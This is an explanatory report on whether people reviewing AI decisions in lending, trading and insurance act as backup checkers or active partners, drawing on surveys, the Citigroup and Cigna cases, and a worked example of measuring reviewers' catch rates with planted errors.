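# Human roles in AI-supported financial decisions: backup checker or active partner

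## The two roles and how AI enters financial decisions

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which transfers look like money laundering, how to divide a client's savings and when to trade. They usually keep a person involved, but people in the field disagree about that person's role. Commonly, the person is a backup checker who reviews the AI's decisions to catch errors. Some researchers and practitioners would prefer an active partner who forms their own judgement, shares the decision with the AI and can change the outcome. Others doubt that human review catches many errors and would rather rely on automated limits and a manager who answers for the results.

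In this report, "AI" ranges from the regression models behind early credit scores to AI agents, which carry out steps by themselves, such as placing an order or moving money. *Evolution of Financial AI* (Asaad, 2026) traces this development over about three decades. Newer models are not always better, and Asaad notes that a gradient-boosted tree (a model built from many small decision trees, in this case trained on past repayments) may outperform a large language model at scoring loan applicants. The question of the human role applies to early credit-scoring models as much as to AI agents.

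### One loan, from application to decision

Suppose someone applies to a lender for $15,000 over four years to pay off credit cards. Software pulls the credit file, checks identity and income, and feeds the data to a model, which estimates a 9% chance that the applicant will default. A policy rule sets the cut-off at 8%, so the system recommends declining the application.

Managers, not the model, chose the 8%, perhaps a year earlier, when they weighed expected losses against the business they would turn away. So human judgement had already entered the decision before this applicant applied. It can enter again when a reviewer sees the recommended decline and either lets it stand or makes an override, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. It can also enter later, if the applicant complains and somebody reopens the file.

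Near the cut-off, a small change in score can reverse a decision. In a credit experiment in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) found that a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the original denial. The reviewer at the invented lender may also face a borderline case without knowing it, because the screen can show "decline" both for an applicant at 9% and for one at 40%.

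The file might also show that the applicant missed three payments two years ago, during a long stay in hospital. This would raise two issues. One is whether the model's risk estimate is wrong, since missed payments during an illness may predict little about next year. The other is whether it is fair for a lender to hold the illness against the applicant even if it does predict default. Better data might settle the first issue, but the second needs somebody with ethical authority, meaning the recognised power to settle questions of fairness, hardship or customer interest that accuracy alone does not answer.

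### Telling a backup check from an active partner

Job titles don't reliably show which role a person holds. A "senior credit decision partner" may only click through recommendations, while a "reviewer" may in practice run the whole case. Asking four questions is a better way to tell the roles apart.

| | Backup check | Active partner |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges first? | The AI | The person, or the person and the AI separately |
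| What does the person see? | The recommendation, often with a score and a few reasons | The case itself, with the AI's view as one input |
| Can the person change the outcome? | Yes, to correct an error | Yes, on any ground the firm recognises, including hardship |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The manager who runs the process; the reviewer answers for the check | The person answers for the decision, alongside that manager |

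In the hospital case, a backup checker looks for a mistake, such as a debt counted twice, and lets the decline stand if there isn't one. An active partner reads the file, judges whether this person can repay, and compares that judgment with the model's 9%. The partner can approve the loan because the missed payments have an explanation that the model had no field for.

Computer science has a similar distinction. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, take up a contrast that Natarajan and colleagues drew between two designs. With "AI in the loop", the human remains the main decision-maker and the AI supplies analysis. With "human in the loop", as they use the phrase, the AI drives the process and a person validates, supervises or handles what the AI passes up. The typical failure in the first design is that people misread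 the AI's output or rely on it too much, while in the second it is the AI's own errors and biases. The first should be judged by the quality of the human's decisions, and the second by the accuracy and reliability of the system. A firm that gives its staff an active role but measures only the model's accuracy will not find out whether their involvement improved decisions.

Real jobs don't always fit the table's columns. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first but has an hour for each case and is free to depart from it falls somewhere between the two. The row on changing the outcome is probably the hardest to fill in accurately, because formal authority, the right to decide, can differ from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. If the reviewer may formally approve any loan, but every override needs a written justification and lowers their place in the team's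 speed ranking, most of the real authority lies with whoever set the cut-off.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is the usual worry about having a human as a backup checker. With an active partner, the usual hope is for complementarity, in which the human and AI together decide better than either would alone. This is hard to achieve, since a partner who improves on the AI's worst decisions but spoils some of its good ones may leave the overall results no better.

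### How much the AI may do

The arrangement depends on the AI's authority as well as the human's role. Han sorts this authority into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The table adapts Han's examples.

| | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Retrieve an applicant's credit data | Recommend loan terms | Issue terms that a person has approved | Approve, deny or price the loan |
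| Wealth management | Bring up information on a client's holdings | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance the portfolio |
| Anti-money-laundering work | Gather evidence on an alert | Recommend what to do with it | Close or escalate the alert once a person agrees | Monitor accounts and act |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute trades and adapt |

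The same software can operate at any of these levels. Han's example is a credit agent that summarises an applicant's file and leaves the lending decision to a human. If the institution gives that agent the power to deny the loan, it must then be able to explain, audit and review what the agent did, even if nothing else changes. Han argues more broadly that firms tend to grant authority once, based on an initial test, although outside suppliers keep updating the underlying models.

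Both backup checkers and active partners can work under "recommend" or "act with approval", so these rungs don't determine which role a person has. On the top rung, nobody takes part in individual cases, and people only set the limits, watch, or review afterwards.

### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

A human in the loop must approve an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and can step in. Cheng and Cheng, like many writers, use "in the loop" for both, so it helps to check what an author means by the term. At the invented lender, a reviewer who must release each approval before any money moves is in the loop. A supervisor who watches a dashboard of automatic approvals and can pause them is on the loop.

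In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw another distinction, independent of this one, between control and oversight. They define control as acting before or during the system's work to prevent failures, such as through a programmed limit on loan size or a required approval. Oversight is either part of management and governance or takes place after the event, as in an audit of last month's declined applications. It mostly works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people a reason to avoid future ones. Oversight that aims to prevent harm needs a control to do so. A supervisor who notices a run of bad approvals can report them, but can't stop more without a way to pause the system.

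Both positions have known weaknesses. A person in the loop who approves outputs that a computer has already settled may add only what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight". A person on the loop must notice a problem, understand it and react before the harm is done, and can fail because of alert fatigue or because events move too fast. A loan application can usually wait an hour for a human, but a trading system often cannot wait a second, so requiring approval there may remove most of the benefit of automating.

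Whether a firm can undo the action matters too. Manheim and Homewood mention bank fraud that staff discover late but in time to reverse the transaction. In such cases, a check after the fact may be good enough. A lender can reopen a wrongful decline only if the applicant has not already borrowed elsewhere on worse terms.

### From the second signature to the automated limit

Banks had employees check each other's work long before they checked models. Under the maker-checker rule, or four-eyes principle, one employee prepares a payment or loan and a second must approve it. The rule guards against mistakes and fraud, and it assumes that either employee could have done the work.

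Human review of models seems to have grown out of that habit. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), which draws on interviews with nine practitioners at UK financial organisations, describes two forms of it: periodic audits of a system's output, and a human in the loop during its training and operation. In finance this work falls under model risk management, the practice of screening and controlling the risks that models bring. Reviewing a model is not exactly like adding the second signature, because a reviewer can redo a colleague's work on a loan file but generally cannot recompute a model's 9%, and so ends up comparing it with their own impression.

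Calls for partnership start from roughly this weakness. Proponents argue that if reviewers cannot redo the AI's work, they should contribute what the model lacks instead. The contrast from Natarajan and colleagues belongs to this line of thought, as does a 2024 paper by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo that Manheim and Homewood discuss. That paper treats "teaming" with an AI as an alternative to supervising it.

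Under the counter-proposal, the same weakness is a reason to rely less on the person. A firm can write down what the system may and may not do, enforce those limits in software, and hold a named manager accountable for them. Manheim and Homewood accept that programmed limits can be enough in narrow applications, but only where designers can specify every situation in which the limits must hold. They reject the idea that automation can remove a firm's need for oversight. Bankers voice a milder version of the counter-proposal. Aurelio Maccario, head of group risk management at the Italian bank UniCredit, describes governance as drawing boundaries and setting rules first, after which "you are ready to run".

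That leaves three positions. Supporters of the backup check think a properly designed human review stops enough errors to justify its cost and leaves the AI to do what it does well. Supporters of the active partner think people add most when they judge for themselves, and that they should make the final decision on ethical questions. Supporters of automated limits think case-by-case review often reassures people without protecting them, and that responsibility belongs with the people who design and run the system. A lender could hold all three views about different products.

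### How much authority AI has now

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms were using AI. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. A further 55% involved some automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions alone but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones.

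Two years later the regulators asked again, this time in detail about agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) came out on 26 October 2026 and drew on 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. The types of authority overlap, since one firm can run several kinds of agent:

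| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Both surveys put full autonomy at 2%, but the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, about two of the 105. The two figures therefore do not show that full autonomy has stayed level. The regulators also warn that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years.

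The 46% of firms that already run agents within fixed rules are using something similar to the automated-limits proposal. But the most common agents help with office work and coding, and no more than 9% of firms used agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to within the next year. Figures about agents also don't cover all the software that can make decisions without a person. An ordinary scoring model with a hard cut-off is not an agent, but it can turn down a borrower without anyone reviewing the decision.

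Large trading firms are also cautious. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

Other surveys have found much higher numbers. Banking Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial firms had AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents some autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. Much of the gap is surely due to the word "autonomy", which can mean anything from filing a document unprompted to granting a mortgage.

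*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of surveyed banking leaders expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 leaders in 31 countries in June and July 2026, with sponsorship from SAS and Microsoft. Ten percent said their banks already worked that way, according to *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (EconoTimes, 2026). Only 18% had fully operational governance processes for their models, and 42% lacked a defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its preset boundaries, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on limits instead of reviewers. Both sponsors sell AI products to banks and stand to gain from reports of fast adoption and missing controls, so the figures deserve some caution. The overall trend has better support, since the FCA's *The Mills Review*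 also describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

Customers, meanwhile, formally hand over very little authority. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. They sorted the conversations about financial services by whether the user wanted information, wanted analysis or advice to shape a choice, or wanted the AI to act. A conversation could fall into more than one category. Requests to act made up 0.3% of these conversations in the United States and 0.1% in India, and nearly all were for budgeting and tracking tasks. Requests for analysis or advice to shape a choice made up 58.6% in the United States and 49.7% in India.

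The tiny share for "act" is a rough estimate. The participants were paid volunteers and mostly young. The researchers, who work at the consultancy Stripe Partners, had so few real examples of this category that they trained their classifier for it largely on synthetic ones. People also seldom ask a chatbot to move money if they think it can't. The large share for "shape" may matter more, because a chatbot that tells someone which loan to take may have a great deal of influence over the choice, even though it has no formal authority.

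### The invented lender in numbers

The lender from the loan example receives 10,000 applications a month. Its AI recommends approving or declining each one, and 4% of the recommendations are wrong, so 400 are wrong and 9,600 are correct. Each error costs $2,000, whether the lender approves someone who will default or declines someone who would have repaid. Real lenders lose different amounts on the two kinds of error, but using one figure keeps the arithmetic simple. If the lender followed every recommendation, errors would cost it $800,000 a month.

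It employs eight reviewers. If they look at every application, each handles 1,250 a month. Over twenty working days of eight hours, that is about 62 a day, or a little under eight minutes per file with no breaks. A reviewer can expect two or three wrong recommendations among those 62 files, and nothing on the screen identifies them.

Two rates measure how well the reviewers do. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI recommendations that they correct. The false-overturn rate is the share of correct AI recommendations that they wrongly change. If the team corrects 100 of the 400 wrong recommendations, its catch rate is 25%. If it also wrongly changes 96 of the 9,600 correct ones, its false-overturn rate is 1%. The corrections save $200,000 and the new errors cost $192,000, so the eight reviewers improve the lender's results by $8,000 a month before their salaries are deducted.

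## Testing whether a backup check catches errors

The invented lender's reviewers corrected 25% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changed 1% of its correct recommendations, but those rates were assumptions. A real lender has to measure them, and it can't get them from its ordinary reports. If the reviewers accepted every recommendation, 96.00% of the lender's decisions would be right. At the assumed rates, 96.04% would be right. A manager who watched only that figure could not tell whether the reviewers had stopped reading the files.

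### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is that errors are rare. A reviewer at the lender sees only two or three a day and seldom learns afterwards which files they were in. Accepting is the right answer 24 times out of 25, and it is also the quickest, so the reviewer gets very little practice at spotting mistakes.

The AI's answer also affects how the reviewer reads the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on several such effects, including automation bias and anchoring. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who opens a file already marked "decline" may well look for reasons to decline, such as three missed payments.

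People who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Experience does not fully protect against such lapses. In one study they cite, experienced software developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, people took fluent wording or citations as a sign of accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from coding and writing. It gives good reasons to expect that loan staff will miss errors, but it does not estimate how many. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about inattentive staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

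Even an alert reviewer may not have enough time. If reading a loan file properly takes 20 minutes, a reviewer can read 24 in an eight-hour day, but each receives 62. If nothing on the screen indicates which files most need a full reading, a reviewer who caught every error in those 24 files would still catch only about 38% of all errors, plus any they noticed while skimming the rest.

The last reason a reviewer can miss an error is that they lack the information needed to detect it. Suppose the lender's software misreads a payslip and records an annual income of $25,000 instead of $52,000. The model recommends declining the loan, and the reviewer's screen also shows an income of $25,000. Because everything on the screen is consistent, studying it longer or more carefully will not help. The reviewer needs to see the payslip or call the applicant.

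The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this worry in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt with the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers gave a task to a machine because it could do the task better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that the machine was doing it well. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the irony, the more the system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, which leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed. A reviewer who last assessed a loan from scratch three years ago is in roughly this position, and a recruit who has only reviewed the AI's recommendations may never acquire the skill.

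### Citigroup's Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders interest but instead paid off the loan. Three people had approved the transfer. All three wrongly thought that a single setting in the payment software would keep the principal inside the bank, but other settings were needed as well.

A second and third approval add much less than they appear to when the approvers think alike. If each of three people catches half of all errors, and their misses are unrelated, only one error in eight gets past all of them. If they all miss the same errors, half get through, the same as with one approver. Firms that count signatures implicitly assume that misses are unrelated, but the approvers at Citibank were much closer to all missing the same errors.

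A federal court ruled in February 2021 that the lenders could keep the money. According to *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), an appeals court overturned that decision, partly because Revlon's debt was not yet due and the transfer was strange enough to put the lenders on notice of a mistake. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) records that Citibank then settled with all ten lenders over the disputed $500 million. The appeals court's reasoning is useful to anyone designing a check because the loan's due date was a clue to the mistake that was available to people who had never seen the payment screen.

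### Citigroup's basket trade

In the second case, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, meaning many stocks in a single instruction. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket worth $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

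The trader checked the value before going on. But an external data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of the index price. The field the trader looked at therefore showed minus 58 million, which was the expected number apart from the sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

A warning window then opened with 711 messages, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, adds that 65 of the messages were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, which a trader could dismiss all at once with one click. The most useful message, about the total size of the basket, was at the bottom of the list and contained no total,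 because the missing data feed had disabled that calculation too. The trader overrode the soft warnings and then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window, which showed the remaining value of about $196 billion, some 3,400 times the intended trade.

Habit is a likely explanation, though nobody can be sure what the trader was thinking. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed the same kind of window when it contained a relevant warning, and indicated that the window came up often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft warnings were appropriate.

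People on the loop did no better. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. As the market fell, they answered clients' questions about the drop, and they called other desks and read newswires to find the cause, although their own monitoring system showed it. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts. It sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

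The trader found the mistake almost by accident at 09:07, eleven minutes after the warnings appeared, while using a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked something correctly. The system should have shown the firm about $1.1 billion long, meaning that it would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed the firm $800 million short, and the short position was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, but the firm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

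Supporters of automated limits can cite this case. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket before anyone could send it, and later automatic controls suspended another $163 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. The equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since 2013.

But the same documents show that automated limits need somebody to test them too. New York's limit was $4 billion, so it would not have stopped a mistaken basket of $3 billion, more than 50 times the trade that the London trader intended. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold for this from 5% to 15% in March 2020, during the pandemic's market turmoil, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. In May 2021 a software bug switched off a check for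 duplicate orders, and the firm's system produced more than a million orders in one stock. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that the firm's monitors received no alert and that the exchange noticed the problem.

### Cigna's claim reviews

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to help decide claims, and its doctors signed off on denials. Citing internal documents and former executives, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files, spending only seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said.

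Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of using its PxDx algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna calls the suit baseless. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

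The case has narrowed since then. A judge dismissed some claims because they were filed too late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left on 12 August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which did not affect the claims of the two remaining plaintiffs. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to let them argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the suit may proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for the end of November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

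The allegation that the doctors' review was empty remains unproven in court. Proving it would not show that the denials were wrong, because a doctor who spends a few seconds on a claim cannot have read the patient's file, but the denial may still be correct under the policy. To learn how many wrongful denials the doctors let through, someone would have to reopen a sample of claims and decide them again.

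### What carries over to modern AI

All three systems were automated, but none was AI in the modern sense. Citigroup's payment and trading software followed fixed rules, and PxDx compared procedures with diagnoses. At Citigroup, people also made the original mistakes, and in the basket trade the software flagged what the person had done, whereas at the lender a person is supposed to flag the machine's mistakes. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often someone will accept a wrong answer from a language model or a wrong credit score.

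The reviewer's situation does carry over, because it doesn't depend on how the software works inside. Approving took one click, while investigating took much longer. Most earlier warnings had probably been harmless. Colleagues shared the same misunderstanding or looked at a field that depended on the same broken feed. The lender's reviewers could face all of these conditions.

Modern AI probably makes some of this worse. An experienced clerk can learn where a fixed rule goes wrong because it fails in the same way each time, but general-purpose AI is less consistent. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its abilities as "jagged", because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A reviewer who has seen a model handle a complicated self-employed applicant well may check a simple salaried applicant less carefully, though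 that may be the file with the mistake. Unlike Citigroup's warning window, a language model can also attach a fluent explanation to a wrong recommendation.

### Planting known errors

A tester can directly measure how many errors a check catches by mixing files with recommendations known to be wrong in among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the European Union's AI Act, also calls for stress tests, arguing that without them oversight may remain "an illusion of control". A carelessly designed test can give a badly misleading answer.

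The lender begins by preparing 200 files. The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, such as a debt counted twice, a misread income, another person's default attributed to the applicant, or a risk estimate that the evidence doesn't support. Two senior underwriters separately decide the right answer for each file, without seeing the AI's recommendation, and discard any file on which they disagree. This gives the test a reliable answer key but removes the borderline cases, so the result will probably overstate the reviewers' accuracy a little.

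Where possible, the tester should put the mistake into the data that the AI reads, rather than only change the word on the reviewer's screen. An error that starts in the income data, for example, shows whether the reviewer has any way to discover it. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time without following a trade through all of them.

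Next, the lender spreads the 200 files over a normal month. Each of the eight reviewers gets 25, or slightly more than one a day, and the share of wrong recommendations rises from 4% to about 6%. If the lender instead held a special test session with 200 wrong files and 1,000 correct ones, one file in six would be wrong, and reviewers would soon notice and start looking harder than usual. Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not when or with which files. Somebody must also intercept every decision on a planted file before it reaches a customer or moves money.

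The false-overturn rate needs correct recommendations. The senior underwriters rework a random sample of the month's ordinary files, again without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided, until they have 1,000 on which the AI was right. The lender then compares both sets with what its reviewers did:

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation wrong (planted) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
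| AI recommendation correct | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The false-overturn rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

Chance affects both figures. For a share *p* measured on *n* files, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 200, this comes to 7 percentage points, so the true catch rate plausibly lies between 43% and 57%. The margin on the 3% is about one point. If the lender had planted only 20 errors and the reviewers had caught ten, the margin would have been 22 points, and the lender would have learned very little. The lender also should not use this test to rank its staff, because each reviewer met only 25 planted errors, which gives a margin of about 20 points per person.

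The margin of error does not account for a poor choice of planted errors. Suppose 100 of the planted files contained a visible slip, such as a duplicated debt, and another 100 contained a bad risk estimate with no visible slip. If the reviewers caught 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the overall catch rate would still be 50%. But if nearly all of the AI's real mistakes are bad risk estimates, the catch rate in normal work would be closer to 20%. Each kind of error is therefore worth reporting separately, even though the margins get wider. The lender should also repeat the test when its supplier updates the model, since the new version may make different mistakes.

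### Separating skill from readiness to override

A catch rate of 50% doesn't necessarily show more skill than the 25% in the earlier example, because a reviewer can raise their catch rate just by overriding more often. Somebody who overrode every recommendation would catch 100% of the errors. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, and it separates a reviewer's skill at spotting errors from their tendency to override.

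The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious the recommendation is. Correct recommendations usually look fine, but some look suspicious, and these impressions form a bell curve. Wrong recommendations form a second bell curve of the same width, which overlaps the first but sits further towards the suspicious end. The reviewer picks a threshold, perhaps without realising it, and overrides any recommendation that looks more suspicious than that.

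The first measure, sensitivity or *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The second, the criterion or *c*, is how far the reviewer's threshold lies from the point midway between them. Both come from the two rates the lender has already measured. In the formulas, *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(3%) is −1.88:

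*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-overturn rate) = 0 − (−1.88) = 1.88

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-overturn rate)] = −½ × (0 − 1.88) = 0.94

A *d*′ of 1.88 means that the reviewers could tell wrong recommendations from correct ones fairly well, while a *d*′ of zero would mean that they could not tell them apart at all. If the theory's assumptions hold, a reviewer who saw one wrong and one correct recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 91% of the time.

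The criterion describes which way reviewers lean. Zero is neutral, a negative value means they lean towards overriding, and the lender's 0.94 means they lean clearly towards accepting. Reviewers who are fairly good at telling errors from correct decisions can therefore still miss half of the errors, because many files look somewhat wrong to them but not wrong enough to act on.

The team in the earlier example, with a catch rate of 25% and a false-overturn rate of 1%, has a *d*′ of 1.65 and a *c* of 1.50. It is slightly less skilled than the tested team and much more reluctant to override. If it kept its skill but were as willing to override as the tested team, overturning 3% of correct recommendations, it would catch about 41% of errors. Most of the gap between its 25% catch rate and the tested team's 50% therefore comes from its greater reluctance to override.

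A strong leaning towards acceptance can be sensible when the AI is usually right, so the lender should not assume that its reviewers ought to be more neutral. With the same skill and a *c* of zero, they would catch 83% of the errors but also spoil 17% of the correct recommendations, which is more than 1,600 good decisions a month. If only 4% of recommendations are wrong and both kinds of mistake cost the lender the same, the best criterion for these reviewers is about 1.69, well above their current one. They would then catch only 23% of errors but spoil just 0.4% of correct recommendations. Working out whether the review improves the lender's total results requires a separate calculation.

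### Warning signs between tests

A lender can't run a full test every week, but its system logs can show signs of trouble between tests. The easiest sign to track is the number of overrides. If reviewers override 20 recommendations in a month when about 400 are wrong, they caught at most 20 errors, or about 5%. This calculation requires a decent estimate of how many recommendations are wrong, because if the AI made only 20 mistakes that month, the reviewers might have caught all of them.

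An override count that seems about right is weaker evidence that the check catches errors. Perfect reviewers at the lender would make 400 overrides a month. At the rates in the test, the real reviewers would make 488, a similar number, but only 200 of those would correct an error.

| Warning sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides near zero | An upper limit on the catch rate, if the firm knows roughly how often the AI is wrong | Whether the reviewers are careless or the AI is very good |
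| Review times too short to read the file | That nobody read the whole file | That the decision was wrong |
| One click clears many warnings | That the reviewer probably did not weigh each warning | Which of the warnings mattered |
| Fewer overrides late in the shift | Possible fatigue or a rush to finish | The cause, since easier files may arrive later in the day |
| Nearly all overrides go in one direction | That reviewers may look for only one kind of mistake | Whether the AI itself errs mainly in that direction |
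| Customers win many reopened cases | That the check misses mistakes that customers notice | Mistakes in customers' favour, or those that nobody disputes |

Review times are informative only when they are short. Spending 40 seconds on a file that takes 20 minutes to read is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read it. A 20-minute review might mean that the reviewer read the file carefully or left it open during a phone call. If managers announce a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by waiting.

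Review times are more useful when combined with the planted errors. The lender can look up how long its reviewers spent on each of the 100 errors they missed. If they passed most of them in under a minute, they were probably skipping files, and the bell curves describe them badly, because a reviewer who reads half the files perfectly and approves the rest unread also has a catch rate of 50%. That reviewer needs fewer files. If they spent 15 minutes on most of the missed errors and accepted them anyway, a lighter workload will not help much, and the lender should find out whether the reviewers had any information that could have revealed the mistakes.

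## Finding out whether a human partner improves the decision

In the invented lender's test, reviewers caught 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturned 3% of its correct recommendations. At those rates, they fix 200 of the AI's 400 errors a month but overturn 288 of its 9,600 correct recommendations. The lender ends the month with 488 errors, 88 more than if it had accepted every recommendation.

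### The condition for a net gain

A person who can change the AI's recommendations reduces errors only if they remove more mistakes than they add:

catch rate × AI's error rate > false-overturn rate × share of correct recommendations

For the lender, the left side is 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.0200, and the right side is 0.03 × 0.96 = 0.0288. They would be equal at a false-overturn rate of about 2.1%. The condition applies equally to backup checkers and active partners because it concerns only the final decisions.

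The reviewers' overrides lead to the same conclusion. If both kinds of error cost the same, the lender gains only when more than half of the overrides are right, and only 41% are.

The 88 extra errors cost the lender $176,000 a month, on top of the reviewers' salaries. But the lender can't yet be certain that its reviewers add errors, because both rates come from samples. Combining their margins of error gives a range from 17 fewer errors a month to 193 more. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 3% rate, so the lender would learn most by checking more of the AI's correct recommendations.

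The same reviewers could be very useful with a worse model. If the AI were wrong on 10% of applications and the reviewers' two rates stayed the same, they would remove 500 errors and add 270. If a new version were wrong on only 1%, they would remove 50 and add 297. A lender that upgrades its model should therefore redo this calculation, even if its staff has not changed.

When a lender's two kinds of error have different costs, each kind of override needs its own accuracy threshold. Suppose a default costs $8,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $2,000. Approving people against the AI's advice then saves money only if the reviewer is right more than four times in five, while declining people against its advice saves money if the reviewer is right more than one time in five.

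### Doing better than either alone

Complementarity is a stricter test because the pair must beat both the human alone and the AI alone. Suppose the lender's underwriters would get 10% of applications wrong without AI, or 1,000 a month, but make 488 errors with its help. The AI's supplier could truthfully advertise that its product halves underwriters' mistakes, even though the lender would do better without the underwriters. A trial that compares only "staff with AI" and "staff without AI" wouldn't detect this.

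How much a partnership could achieve depends on whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. If the underwriters' errors are unrelated to the AI's, the 10,000 applications divide up like this:

| | Underwriter right | Underwriter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,640 | 960 |
| AI wrong | 360 | 40 |

The underwriter and the AI disagree on 1,320 applications, and the AI is right on 960 of those. The lender would make 1,000 errors if it always followed the underwriter and 400 if it always followed the AI. To beat the AI alone, it needs to settle more than 73% of the disagreements correctly, perhaps by calling the applicant or asking for another payslip. If it settled all of them correctly, only 40 errors would remain.

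Suppose instead that the underwriters also misjudge 300 of the 400 applications that the AI gets wrong. They agree with the AI on those 300, so nobody reviews them again, and even a perfect way of settling disagreements would leave 300 errors.

A human partner can improve the decision by knowing facts the model doesn't have, or by making different mistakes from the model. But neither helps much unless the partner can also tell when to defer to the model.

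### A savings bank gives its bankers the final say

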